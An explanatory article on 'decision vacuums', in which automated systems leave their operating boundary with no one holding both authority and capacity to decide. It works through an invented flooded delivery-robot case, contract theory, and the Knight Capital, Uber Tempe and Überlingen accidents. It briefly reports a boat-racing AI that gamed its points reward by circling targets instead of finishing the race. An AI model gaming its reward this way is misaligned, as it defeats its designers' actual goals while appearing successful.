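# Decision vacuums: AI systems outside their boundaries with no one assigned to decide

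## What is a decision vacuum?

A decision vacuum occurs when a situation requires a decision but no person or rule has both the authority and the means to make it in time. The idea applies mainly to automated systems. A vehicle, robot or software agent is designed and approved for a limited range of situations, and sooner or later it meets one outside that range. Often this does no harm, because a person takes over or an existing rule happens to fit. Problems arise when the decision is urgent and nobody has arranged who will make it.

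In an invented example, a company runs a delivery robot designed for ordinary pavements and marked crossings. Until midnight, the company staffs a help line where a remote worker can look through the robot's cameras and advise it. Just after two one morning, the robot is on a traffic island in the middle of a wide road when a drain backs up. Water covers the crossing on both sides and begins to climb the island. The robot could go forward through water of unknown depth, go back the way it came, or stay until the current pushes it into traffic. Its software detects the water, stops the wheels and sends a request to the unstaffed help line. The engineers wrote no instruction for an unanswered request, so the wheels stay locked and the robot keeps repeating the request.

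Two people might have helped. A guard at the company's depot can see the robot's camera feed, but the company does not allow guards to move robots. The operations director, who is allowed to send any robot anywhere, is asleep.

The flood, at least, is plausible. In November 2026 several of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco, where floodwater was up to three feet deep in places, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

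### The operating boundary

A system's operating boundary is the set of limits within which its makers designed it to act and its approvers cleared it to act. For automated road vehicles, the usual term is "operational design domain". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving, which includes weather, geography, time of day and road features among the possible limits. The standard also distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice to a vehicle that still drives itself. The robot's help line offers only remote assistance.

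For robots, a boundary probably has to cover more than the street and the weather. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, rejects broad labels such as "indoor operation" and recommends that the boundary also specify the payload, how close people are, the communication conditions and the supervision. By that standard, the robot left its boundary when the help line closed at midnight, two hours before there was any water, whereas by the company's looser description it left only when the drain backed up.

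A system can leave its boundary without creating a decision vacuum. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) gives each operating domain exit conditions that determine in advance whether control passes to another mode with its own limits, a human driver, a remote operator or an oversight system. The delivery robot had such an exit, but no one was there to take control.

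### Authority, capacity, control and responsibility

People who study human-machine systems distinguish between authority, capacity, control and responsibility, which people tend to conflate in ordinary speech. Authority is the recognised right to make a given decision. Capacity, which much of the literature calls ability, is the information, skill, time and attention needed to make that decision well. Control is actual influence over what happens. Responsibility is the duty to see to something beforehand and to answer for it afterwards.

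On the traffic island, capacity, authority, control and responsibility are split among different parties. The guard has much of the capacity but no authority. That belongs to the director, who has no capacity while asleep. The robot has control only in the sense that nothing but its motors can move it off the island. Responsibility presumably lies with the company, but that doesn't help anyone at ten past two.

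Earlier work in the field proposed an ordering for these quantities, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies to AI systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

This is a rule for designers, not a measurement, since authority has no unit. No one should be responsible for more than they have the right to control, or have the right to control more than they are able to. The company would have broken the left half if it had told the guard to "look after the robots at night" while forbidding guards to move them. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calls this a "responsibility-authority double bind". The sleeping director breaks the right half. *Meaningful human control* states that final authority does not empower a person who lacks the ability to use it.

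The ordering is useful, but it will not find every decision vacuum. Suppose the company notices the problem with the director and withdraws the director's night-time authority. Now nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, because nobody has any authority. Everyone passes the test, but the robot is still on the island. The test misses this vacuum because it checks each person separately, and avoiding a vacuum requires at least one person or rule to have both authority and capacity.

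### Six things a working transfer needs

Passing a decision from a machine to someone who can make it takes several steps, and each can fail separately. In the flooded crossing example, the outcome depends on which step fails.

1. The system detects that it has reached its limit. Suppose the robot's software classifies the flooded crossing as wet tarmac. The robot rolls in. No request goes out, and the guard and the director learn that there was a decision to make when someone finds the wreck. This vacuum is the hardest to notice while it lasts, because every screen looks normal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets out what a designer should specify for each condition a system monitors: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and the authority who must resolve the event. In this version of the story the company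 has done none of that for water.

2. It tells someone. Here the software does register the water, but the flood has also knocked out the local phone mast. The people are ready and know nothing. Brettin and colleagues work through a road version. An automated car reaches roadworks outside its operating boundary and calls a remote operator, who guides it in, and then the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and its engineers never designed the driving system for roadworks. The car is in what they call an "undefined state": it might hit a worker, or brake at full force and cause a crash from behind.

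3. A named recipient accepts. In the original story nobody is there to accept. A busier company could get the same result with two people on shift, if the alarm appears on both screens and each supposes that the other has it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives this as the reason to make every transfer explicit, with a record of who took control, when, on what information, and whether they really assumed it. Engineers on HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, built acceptance into the machine. The automation withdrew only on a clear sign from the driver, such as hands on the wheel with some force on the wheel or pedals, or the press of a button.

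4. The recipient has authority. The guard picks up the request and can tell from the picture that the way back is shallow. The company's rules forbid the obvious order. A sensible guard might well break them, but a company that counts on this has not assigned the decision to anyone. It could have given the guard residual authority, meaning the right to decide whatever the written rules do not cover.

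5. The recipient has capacity in the time left. This time the request wakes the director. Say the water will reach the motors four minutes after it first covers the crossing. The software takes 40 seconds to register it and 5 to send the request. The director answers after 90 seconds, needs 60 to log in and another 60 to make sense of a dark, tilted picture. That comes to 255 seconds, and the robot had 240. Nobody was slow. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, build the clock into their definition: a person has capacity only if they can work out, within the available window, what the decision rests on and how it might go wrong. A fuller handover message, one with the hazard, the possible actions and the time remaining, would have saved the director some of that last minute.

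6. A default action covers silence. The default action is what the system does if no one answers. For AI agents that pass tasks to one another, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest an agreement that names a backup agent and moves the task to it automatically when the first agent misses a deadline. For road vehicles the usual aim is a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Even here the question of who acts is less settled than one might expect. Brettin and colleagues compare the standards: under SAE J3016 a user or the driving system brings the vehicle to that state, under ISO/TR 4804 the driving system does, and the definition in ISO 21448 has no actor in it.

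A sound default action can make up for failures in four of the other five conditions. If the message does not get through, nobody accepts it, or the person who accepts it lacks the right or the time to decide, the robot gets no valid answer and can fall back on its default. The default does not help when detection fails, because the robot has not asked for a decision and is not waiting for a reply. If a company can afford only one improvement, the choice between better detection and a better default depends on whether its robots more often fail to notice floods or fail to get a valid answer from a person.

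A decision vacuum can exist even though a machine always does something and so, in a sense, has a default for every situation. There is a vacuum if nobody chose that default for the situation. The robot on the island locked its wheels, but nobody had chosen that as the response to rising water. If the director had thought about floods and written "stay put and flash the lights", there would have been no vacuum at ten past two, because someone would have made the decision in advance, though it might still have been a bad one.

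Blanket rules make it harder to tell whether there is a decision vacuum. "If in doubt, stop" covers the flood on paper, though its author may never have thought of water. But the definition requires means as well as authority, and a rule that ignores the surroundings lacks means in much the same way as a director who has no picture of the situation. Brettin and colleagues similarly argue that an emergency manoeuvre that stops a car without analysing its environment does not deserve the name "minimal risk". Whether a blanket stop is good enough therefore depends on where the machine is.

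### The moment of action and the judgement afterwards

A decision vacuum exists while there is still something to decide, whereas any responsibility gap comes to light later. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) credits Andreas Matthias with coining the term in 2004 for cases in which machines act in ways their manufacturer could not foresee. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps are real, but the distinction holds either way.

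A decision vacuum and a responsibility gap can each occur without the other. Suppose the robot floats into the lane and a motorcyclist hits it. There is a vacuum but no responsibility gap, because the company could easily be blamed for closing its help line at midnight and leaving its robots out. If instead the water drains away at a quarter past two and the robot rolls home, there was still a vacuum, but no harm for anyone to answer for. Now suppose an alert supervisor with full authority and a clear picture of the situation gives a sensible order, and a machine-learned controller responds in a way nobody could have predicted. If responsibility gaps exist at all, they exist in cases like this, where there is no vacuum because someone held the decision throughout.

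Accountability belongs to the later stage too. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses Bovens's (2007) definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A court or regulator can do this after the incident, and may even get the help line staffed by the following winter, but it cannot get the robot moved during the incident.

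### Other "vacuums"

"Decision vacuum" is not a standard term, and two similar phrases are in circulation with meanings of their own. The nearest is the "responsibility vacuum" of Romanchuk and Bondar. They write about software firms where AI agents produce code and a human must approve each change. For a decision D and any entity E, their definition runs:

ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

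This means that a decision occurred and no one had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Changing "occurred" to "is needed now" and letting E range over rules as well as people gives something close to a decision vacuum. The change matters in practice because nobody approves anything on the traffic island, while in their firms somebody does press "approve". That person usually has too little time to read what the agents have produced, but the log still shows a name and a completed procedure.

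An earlier and looser use comes from hospitals. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. They use "responsibility vacuum" to describe upkeep that no one takes on, specifically checking whether a model still performs as it did when the hospital installed it. One interviewee recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. That case involved no single urgent moment, but such neglect can lead to decision vacuums because nobody knows when an unchecked system has passed its limits.

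The term "accountability vacuum" mostly concerns what happens after harm is done. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) uses it for situations where AI systems can take consequential actions faster than institutions can attribute responsibility or repair the harm. The paper gives three causes: many contributors to the chain of events, gaps in the law, and machines that act before a human can step in. Only the third overlaps with decision vacuums.

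Tomašev and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for long chains in which one agent delegates to another and the person who started the chain cannot reasonably audit its far end. They propose checkpoints where an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human for fresh authority. Halting works only if the human is there to answer and the task can safely wait. Otherwise the agent ends up like the robot, stopped and calling a help line that no one answers, even though the checkpoint was meant to keep someone accountable.

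## Can better boundaries rule out a decision vacuum?

The obvious remedy is to give the delivery robot better rules. The company adds a rule about water after the flood and a rule about ice after the next incident, in the hope that the robot will eventually meet only situations its engineers have already decided. The usual objection is that no finite set of rules anticipates every situation, and some of the situations left over will need a decision, so someone must hold residual authority.

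The conclusion is good advice, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks. A rulebook can cover every case by ending with "in any other case, stop". The more important questions are whether the AI system can identify which rule applies and whether that rule leads to an acceptable result.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

The argument comes from economics, where the rulebook is a contract between two firms. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. In their simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the press decides. Grossman and Hart define ownership as control over every use of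 an asset that the owner has not given up by contract. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow this to the power to keep other people from using the asset.

It matters who holds the residual right, meaning the right to decide what a contract leaves open. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long contract on quantity, quality and price, but ten years later they run into a problem with ash, which neither had thought to mention. If the mine's owner holds the residual right, the mine can deliver ashy coal and charge heavily for anything cleaner. If the power plant has bought the mine, it can order the cleaner coal, but the mine's manager then needs permission to try out a new idea and so has less reason to come up with one. Who should hold the residual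 right depends on whose effort matters more.

Only part of this applies to a robot in a flood. In Grossman and Hart's model, the damage happens early, when a firm invests less than it should because it fears the other side will take advantage of it later. Once the surprise has arrived, both sides see it clearly and bargain to an efficient result at no cost. With four minutes left on a traffic island, there is no time to bargain.

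Ownership also determines only who has authority. On this theory, the company always held the residual right because it owns the robot, but the decision vacuum still arose.

Later economics does address the gap between having the right to decide and having the means. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to AI. It uses Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, which is close to the distinction between authority and capacity. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a well-informed boss can even be a drawback, because an employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to find things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the same might hold for a future AI system that acts strategically, though they call this part of their argument speculative.

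Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly compare a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's actions in each situation. Designers leave reward functions incomplete for much the same reasons that firms leave gaps in contracts. They cannot think of everything, thinking costs money, they do not yet know how to make a machine learn some of what they value, and sometimes they would rather wait for better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

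They illustrate this with an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk round the vase. Her contract does not mention vases either, but law and custom cover what it leaves out, and she knows how her employer or a court would treat a breakage and how she would feel about it.

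This weakens the claim that a particular person must always be available to exercise residual authority. Shared norms are sometimes enough, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want research on machines that can predict what a community would condemn. But even the human worker has to notice the vase, and in hard cases she and her employer may need lawyers and courts to settle what the contract implied.

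### Is incompleteness unavoidable?

As a remark about practice, "nobody can foresee everything" seems safe. Economists have found it surprisingly hard to turn into a theorem.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, point out that people who cannot foresee events may still foresee their possible payoffs. They can sign a contract about those payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened, using a procedure that gives them an incentive to be truthful. Maskin and Tirole prove that, in the models economists usually study, the parties then do as well as if they could describe the future in advance. The result holds only if the parties can put probabilities on their future payoffs and either can commit themselves not to renegotiate or are at least slightly averse to risk. Hart concedes that he is not comfortable with the assumptions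 needed to escape this result, and he knows of no contract that uses such a procedure.

The result is a bigger problem for the economists' theory than for the case against relying on rulebooks, because someone has to be there later to fill in the details. The delivery company could replace all its rules with "keep the expected loss as small as possible" and never mention floods, but it would still need night staff, or software that estimates losses well enough to replace them.

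Could some events resist description however long the contract grew? Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Contingencies*, built a model in which they do. Each state of the world is an endless list of yes-or-no features, and a contract may mention only finitely many of them. The model contains an uncertain event Z such that, for every event A that a contract can describe,

μ(Z | A) = μ(Z)

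where μ stands for probability. Knowing that A has happened never changes the odds of Z, so a longer clause is no help at all. To get this result the model needs a countable set of states and a non-standard kind of probability, one that adds up properly over finitely many events but not over infinitely many. Al-Najjar and his co-authors show that any model with the properties they want needs both. In earlier work with a continuum of states and ordinary probabilities, Anderlini and Felli had found the opposite: finite contracts could come as close as one liked to the ideal, measured by the parties' expected utility.

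So there is no general proof that finite rulebooks must fall badly short. But being close to ideal on average is little comfort to a safety engineer, because such a rulebook could still have no entry for a flooded traffic island.

### What a catch-all rule leaves open

It is easy to make a list of rules formally complete. Ending it with "in any other case, stop" gives an instruction for every possible input, and software can check that no input lacks one. Because one extra line removes the incompleteness, incompleteness alone cannot prove that a vacuum must occur. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, describe an automatic check for requirements written as tables. It finds missing cases and nondeterminism, where the requirements allow more than one behaviour in the same situation. But the tables cover only quantities that the software monitors, so if it doesn't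 monitor water depth, a table can pass the check without a row for floods.

Lawyers have their own catch-all, the principle that whatever the law does not forbid, it permits. According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems*, Alchourrón and Bulygin showed that this principle cannot guarantee a complete legal order. Ruiz Manero and Bayón later defended a different sort of completeness, based on the rules of adjudication: even when the law has no answer ready, it always has rules for how a judge must reach one. This again relies on residual authority, here held by a judge who can take months to decide.

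The catch-all's worst weakness, which it shares with any default action, is that it does nothing when detection fails. In practice, the engineers install the rule "if the software classifies the situation as other, stop". The box-carrying robot could have that rule and still break the vase if its software couldn't tell a path with a vase from a path without one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also recall a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points. The system found that it could score well by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. Points were its only measure of success and it was scoring well, so a rule for unfamiliar situations would probably never have come into play.

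A rulebook with a catch-all can be complete on paper and still be misapplied when software misjudges whether a robot is outside its operating boundary. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet makes 10,000 trips a month and leaves its boundary on 100 of them. The software detects 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900. The catch-all then halts 90 robots that were outside their boundary and 198 that were not, while ten robots carry on under rules meant for some other situation. Engineers can make the software more sensitive, which will reduce the ten misses but increase the 198 false alarms.

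Even when detection works, a single response has to cover every leftover case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the vase example to show how this can fail. The boxes might hold medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients, who believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. "Disturb as little as possible" and "stop" are both the wrong rule for the first case. Stopping can also do harm on a live road, as discussed in a later section.

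A catch-all does not help when two rules conflict, because it applies only where no other rule does. If the box carrier can meet her deadline only by breaking the vase, "finish by noon" and "break nothing" both apply, so the catch-all does not. A check like Heitmeyer's can expose the conflict if both conditions are in the table, and the engineers can then rank the rules. But ranking "break nothing" above "finish by noon" decides every such conflict in advance, including one that arises when the boxes hold the medical equipment.

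### A rule that includes its own failures

In August, Li and Zhao (2026) proposed a richer kind of rule in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*. They think organisations typically give an AI system the procedure but leave out what experienced staff know about where it goes wrong. Their format, O-I-B-A-R, stands for OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. OPEN states a judgement and the setting in which it might fail. The rule itself needs three parts. Li and Zhao work through them for a customer-service agent that is handling a dispute over a price or refund and has an existing rule to sympathise before discussing solutions.

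- **When the action is justified (IS):** the customer is visibly upset and has not yet said what they want.
- **Where it fails (BUT):** a customer asked several times how much the refund would be, the agent went on sympathising, and the customer became more frustrated.
- **What the agent must find out first (the "suspension"):** does this customer need to be heard, or to be given a figure?

The BUT line has to be a real or testable failure. The incident introduces something the original rule never mentioned, the kind of help the customer needs, whereas "The customer is not upset" would only negate the IS line. Li and Zhao want each pair of cases to differ in one such variable, so that the failure points to one question. If the answer is "a figure", the agent moves to the amount, the conditions and the timing (ACTION). If the customer then rejects the amount because similar customers got more,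 the kind of help needed cannot explain that failure, and the company may have to add perceived fairness as a variable (RESULT).

The agent hands over to a person under one condition:

handover ⇔ a decision-critical value cannot be resolved reliably

The size of a refund is probably in a database, and software should fetch it. What an angry customer needs may be clear only from the conversation, and if the software cannot tell, a person must judge. Handing that person the open question is clearly better than "escalate complex cases", because they learn what they are there to decide. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds, without data, that assumptions and doubts can drop out as analysis passes between competent people, until the executive with authority to approve it can no longer see its weak points. Handing over an open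 question might also ease this problem, because it at least puts the doubt first.

The delivery robot could use the same format. Crossing is justified when the signal is green and no traffic is coming. That justification failed when an earlier robot crossed on green through standing water and stalled. The robot therefore has to establish how deep the water is, and hands over if it cannot measure the depth. Whoever answers will know what to look for, but at ten past two the question still goes to an unstaffed help line. Li and Zhao's condition determines when to hand over and what to ask, but it contains no deadline. They do allow a system to act on an explicit assumption about the missing value, so the company could add "if nobody answers within a minute, assume the water is too deep to cross". Someone has to think of that rule before the flood, and someone has to have recalled or imagined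 a robot stalling in water to write the BUT line.

Li and Zhao support the format with a logical proposition and a short script that encodes it. The proposition applies directly to catch-alls. If a system records only whether the IS condition holds, a known failure and an unresolved case both appear as "not IS". Any fixed policy that relies on that record alone must treat them alike, although the known failure calls for a different action and the unresolved case calls for a question. The proposition is correct, but it does not show that people or machines decide better with the longer rules. Li and Zhao offer five hypotheses about that, including that the format will reduce both missed and unnecessary escalations. They outline a trial that would compare ordinary rules with theirs on held-out incidents, but report no results. They also accept that the case for their proposal would be weaker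 if analysts could not agree on the variables, or if a ready-made checklist worked as well.

They are careful about when a company may consider its list of variables finished. If T cases in a row reveal no new variable, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance p that the next case reveals one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/T) ≤ ln(1/δ) / T

A record of 1,000 uneventful trips cannot exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, an average of about three trips in every thousand that depend on something the rules do not mention. This calculation assumes that trips are independent and conditions do not change, so trips made in a dry summer are poor evidence about trips in November.

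It also assumes that people report what goes wrong. Li and Zhao warn of "silence-induced false stability", in which staff who fear blame stop describing failures, and the list of variables looks finished because nobody is adding to it. A guard who once broke the rules to move a robot out of a puddle has good reason to keep quiet about it, and the company then never learns of the incident that could have led to its rule about water.

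## What happened in accidents where it was unclear who should decide?

A fatal crash or a loss of several hundred million dollars is harder to keep quiet than a minor accident, such as a robot ending up in a puddle, because investigators collect logs, recordings and testimony. The records of four events are detailed enough to show who or what was deciding, minute by minute and sometimes second by second.

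Two of the four accidents involved AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2025 an AI camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported a gun where there was none. The other two involved older automation that followed fixed rules. In 2012 the order-routing software of the stockbroker Knight Capital ran out of control, and in 2002 two aircraft fitted with collision-avoidance equipment hit each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany.

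At Knight and in Tempe, nobody acted in time, while at Überlingen and Kenwood more than one party acted and their decisions conflicted. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by Nancy Leveson, describes how the French psychologist Jacques Leplat named both kinds of problem. He observed that accidents often happen in boundary areas, where the duties of two controllers (people or machines) meet and are poorly defined, and in overlap areas, where two or more controllers act on the same process. In a boundary area at one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the transport and furnace departments each expected the other to repair it. In an overlap area, two orders may each make sense alone but be impossible to follow together.

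When more than one decider has authority over the same decision, a person or rule has to settle which one to obey. If none is assigned to do that, the overlap leaves a decision vacuum about whom to obey.

### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, took in each customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

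The fault began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a running count of shares to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Then, in late July 2012, it installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

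Between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. When trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

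Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen lagged in heavy trading and did not show the account's limit. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

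The first two of the six steps in a transfer partly happened, since a system detected an error and sent messages about it. The third failed because nobody had the job of reading them. What went wrong after 9:30 is harder to classify. The SEC found that there was no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance to technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. It did not find that everyone lacked the right to disconnect the router, and presumably several senior people had it. Cutting a broker off from the market also stops the orders that customers want, so it is understandable that engineers with no instructions and only a guess at the cause would look for the bug first.

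Knight had no default action either. It had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software stopped trading when the account passed it. The unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have halted trading almost at once. Such a stop might occasionally have interrupted legitimate trading, but Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

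The loss of more than $460 million pushed Knight Capital to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced that the settlement was its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed code, whether firm-wide limits blocked orders automatically, and how its staff responded to incidents. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to examine their own controls in light of the allegations.

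Knight had received a warning of sorts ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for making only changes meant to prevent that exact problem. Knight's response was much like the delivery company writing a rule about water after the flood.

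### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system was following a mapped route through Tempe at about 44 mph. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing the road, well away from any crosswalk. One operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

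| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle; the software predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The software sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | The steering plan no longer works; the software recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second |
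| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they encountered such people routinely. The car was within the operating boundary Uber had set, which covered roads, speed and weather, but the software could not handle the situation.

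Uber's engineers built in the one-second pause because they were worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when it began. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limit of 7 metres per second squared could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph if it had braked at its limit from the moment the software recognised the emergency, with the braking building up as quickly as Uber later allowed.

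Uber had assigned emergencies to the operator, so on paper there was no decision vacuum. Its procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

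It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Until autumn 2017 each car had carried two people. Uber then merged their jobs, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. She had authority throughout and would have had capacity if she had been watching, but Uber had left itself few ways to find out that she wasn't. The crash of Air France 447 in 2009 raised the separate question of whether people, even trained airline pilots, can watch a machine that well for hours.

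Uber had also disabled an automatic backup that could have braked without the driver. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to prioritize between commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated the crash, assuming its sensors worked ideally. In the simulation, its equipment warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

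Uber stopped its road tests immediately and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and Uber monitored the operators' attention in real time. The new software no longer waited one second before braking, braked even when it could only make a collision less severe, and allowed for people who cross in the middle of a block. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on because engineers had by then decided when each system's commands would take priority.

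In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

### The Überlingen collision

Uber and Volvo had time to deal with an overlap during design, but two airline crews faced one in flight and had less than a minute to resolve it.

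Large aircraft carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, as a last resort in case air traffic control fails to keep them apart. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were flying on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the sequence of events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

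| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew start down; TCAS advises them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain begins to follow the advisory |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
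| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent; the controller does not take it in |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet; all 71 people die |

In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no assigned role on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

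In describing TCAS, the Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but its regulations also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. Neither those regulations nor the documents of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets worldwide aviation rules, clearly specified what a crew should do when a controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted ICAO's rules in different ways.

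The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. They collided about 1,100 feet below the height at which both had been cruising. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev, on the same descent, would have passed well beneath them. If the Tupolev's crew had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the Boeing would have passed underneath. There are still good reasons to put TCAS first. It gives both crews coordinated instructions at the same moment, and it doesn't depend on ground equipment, which was in a poor state that night.

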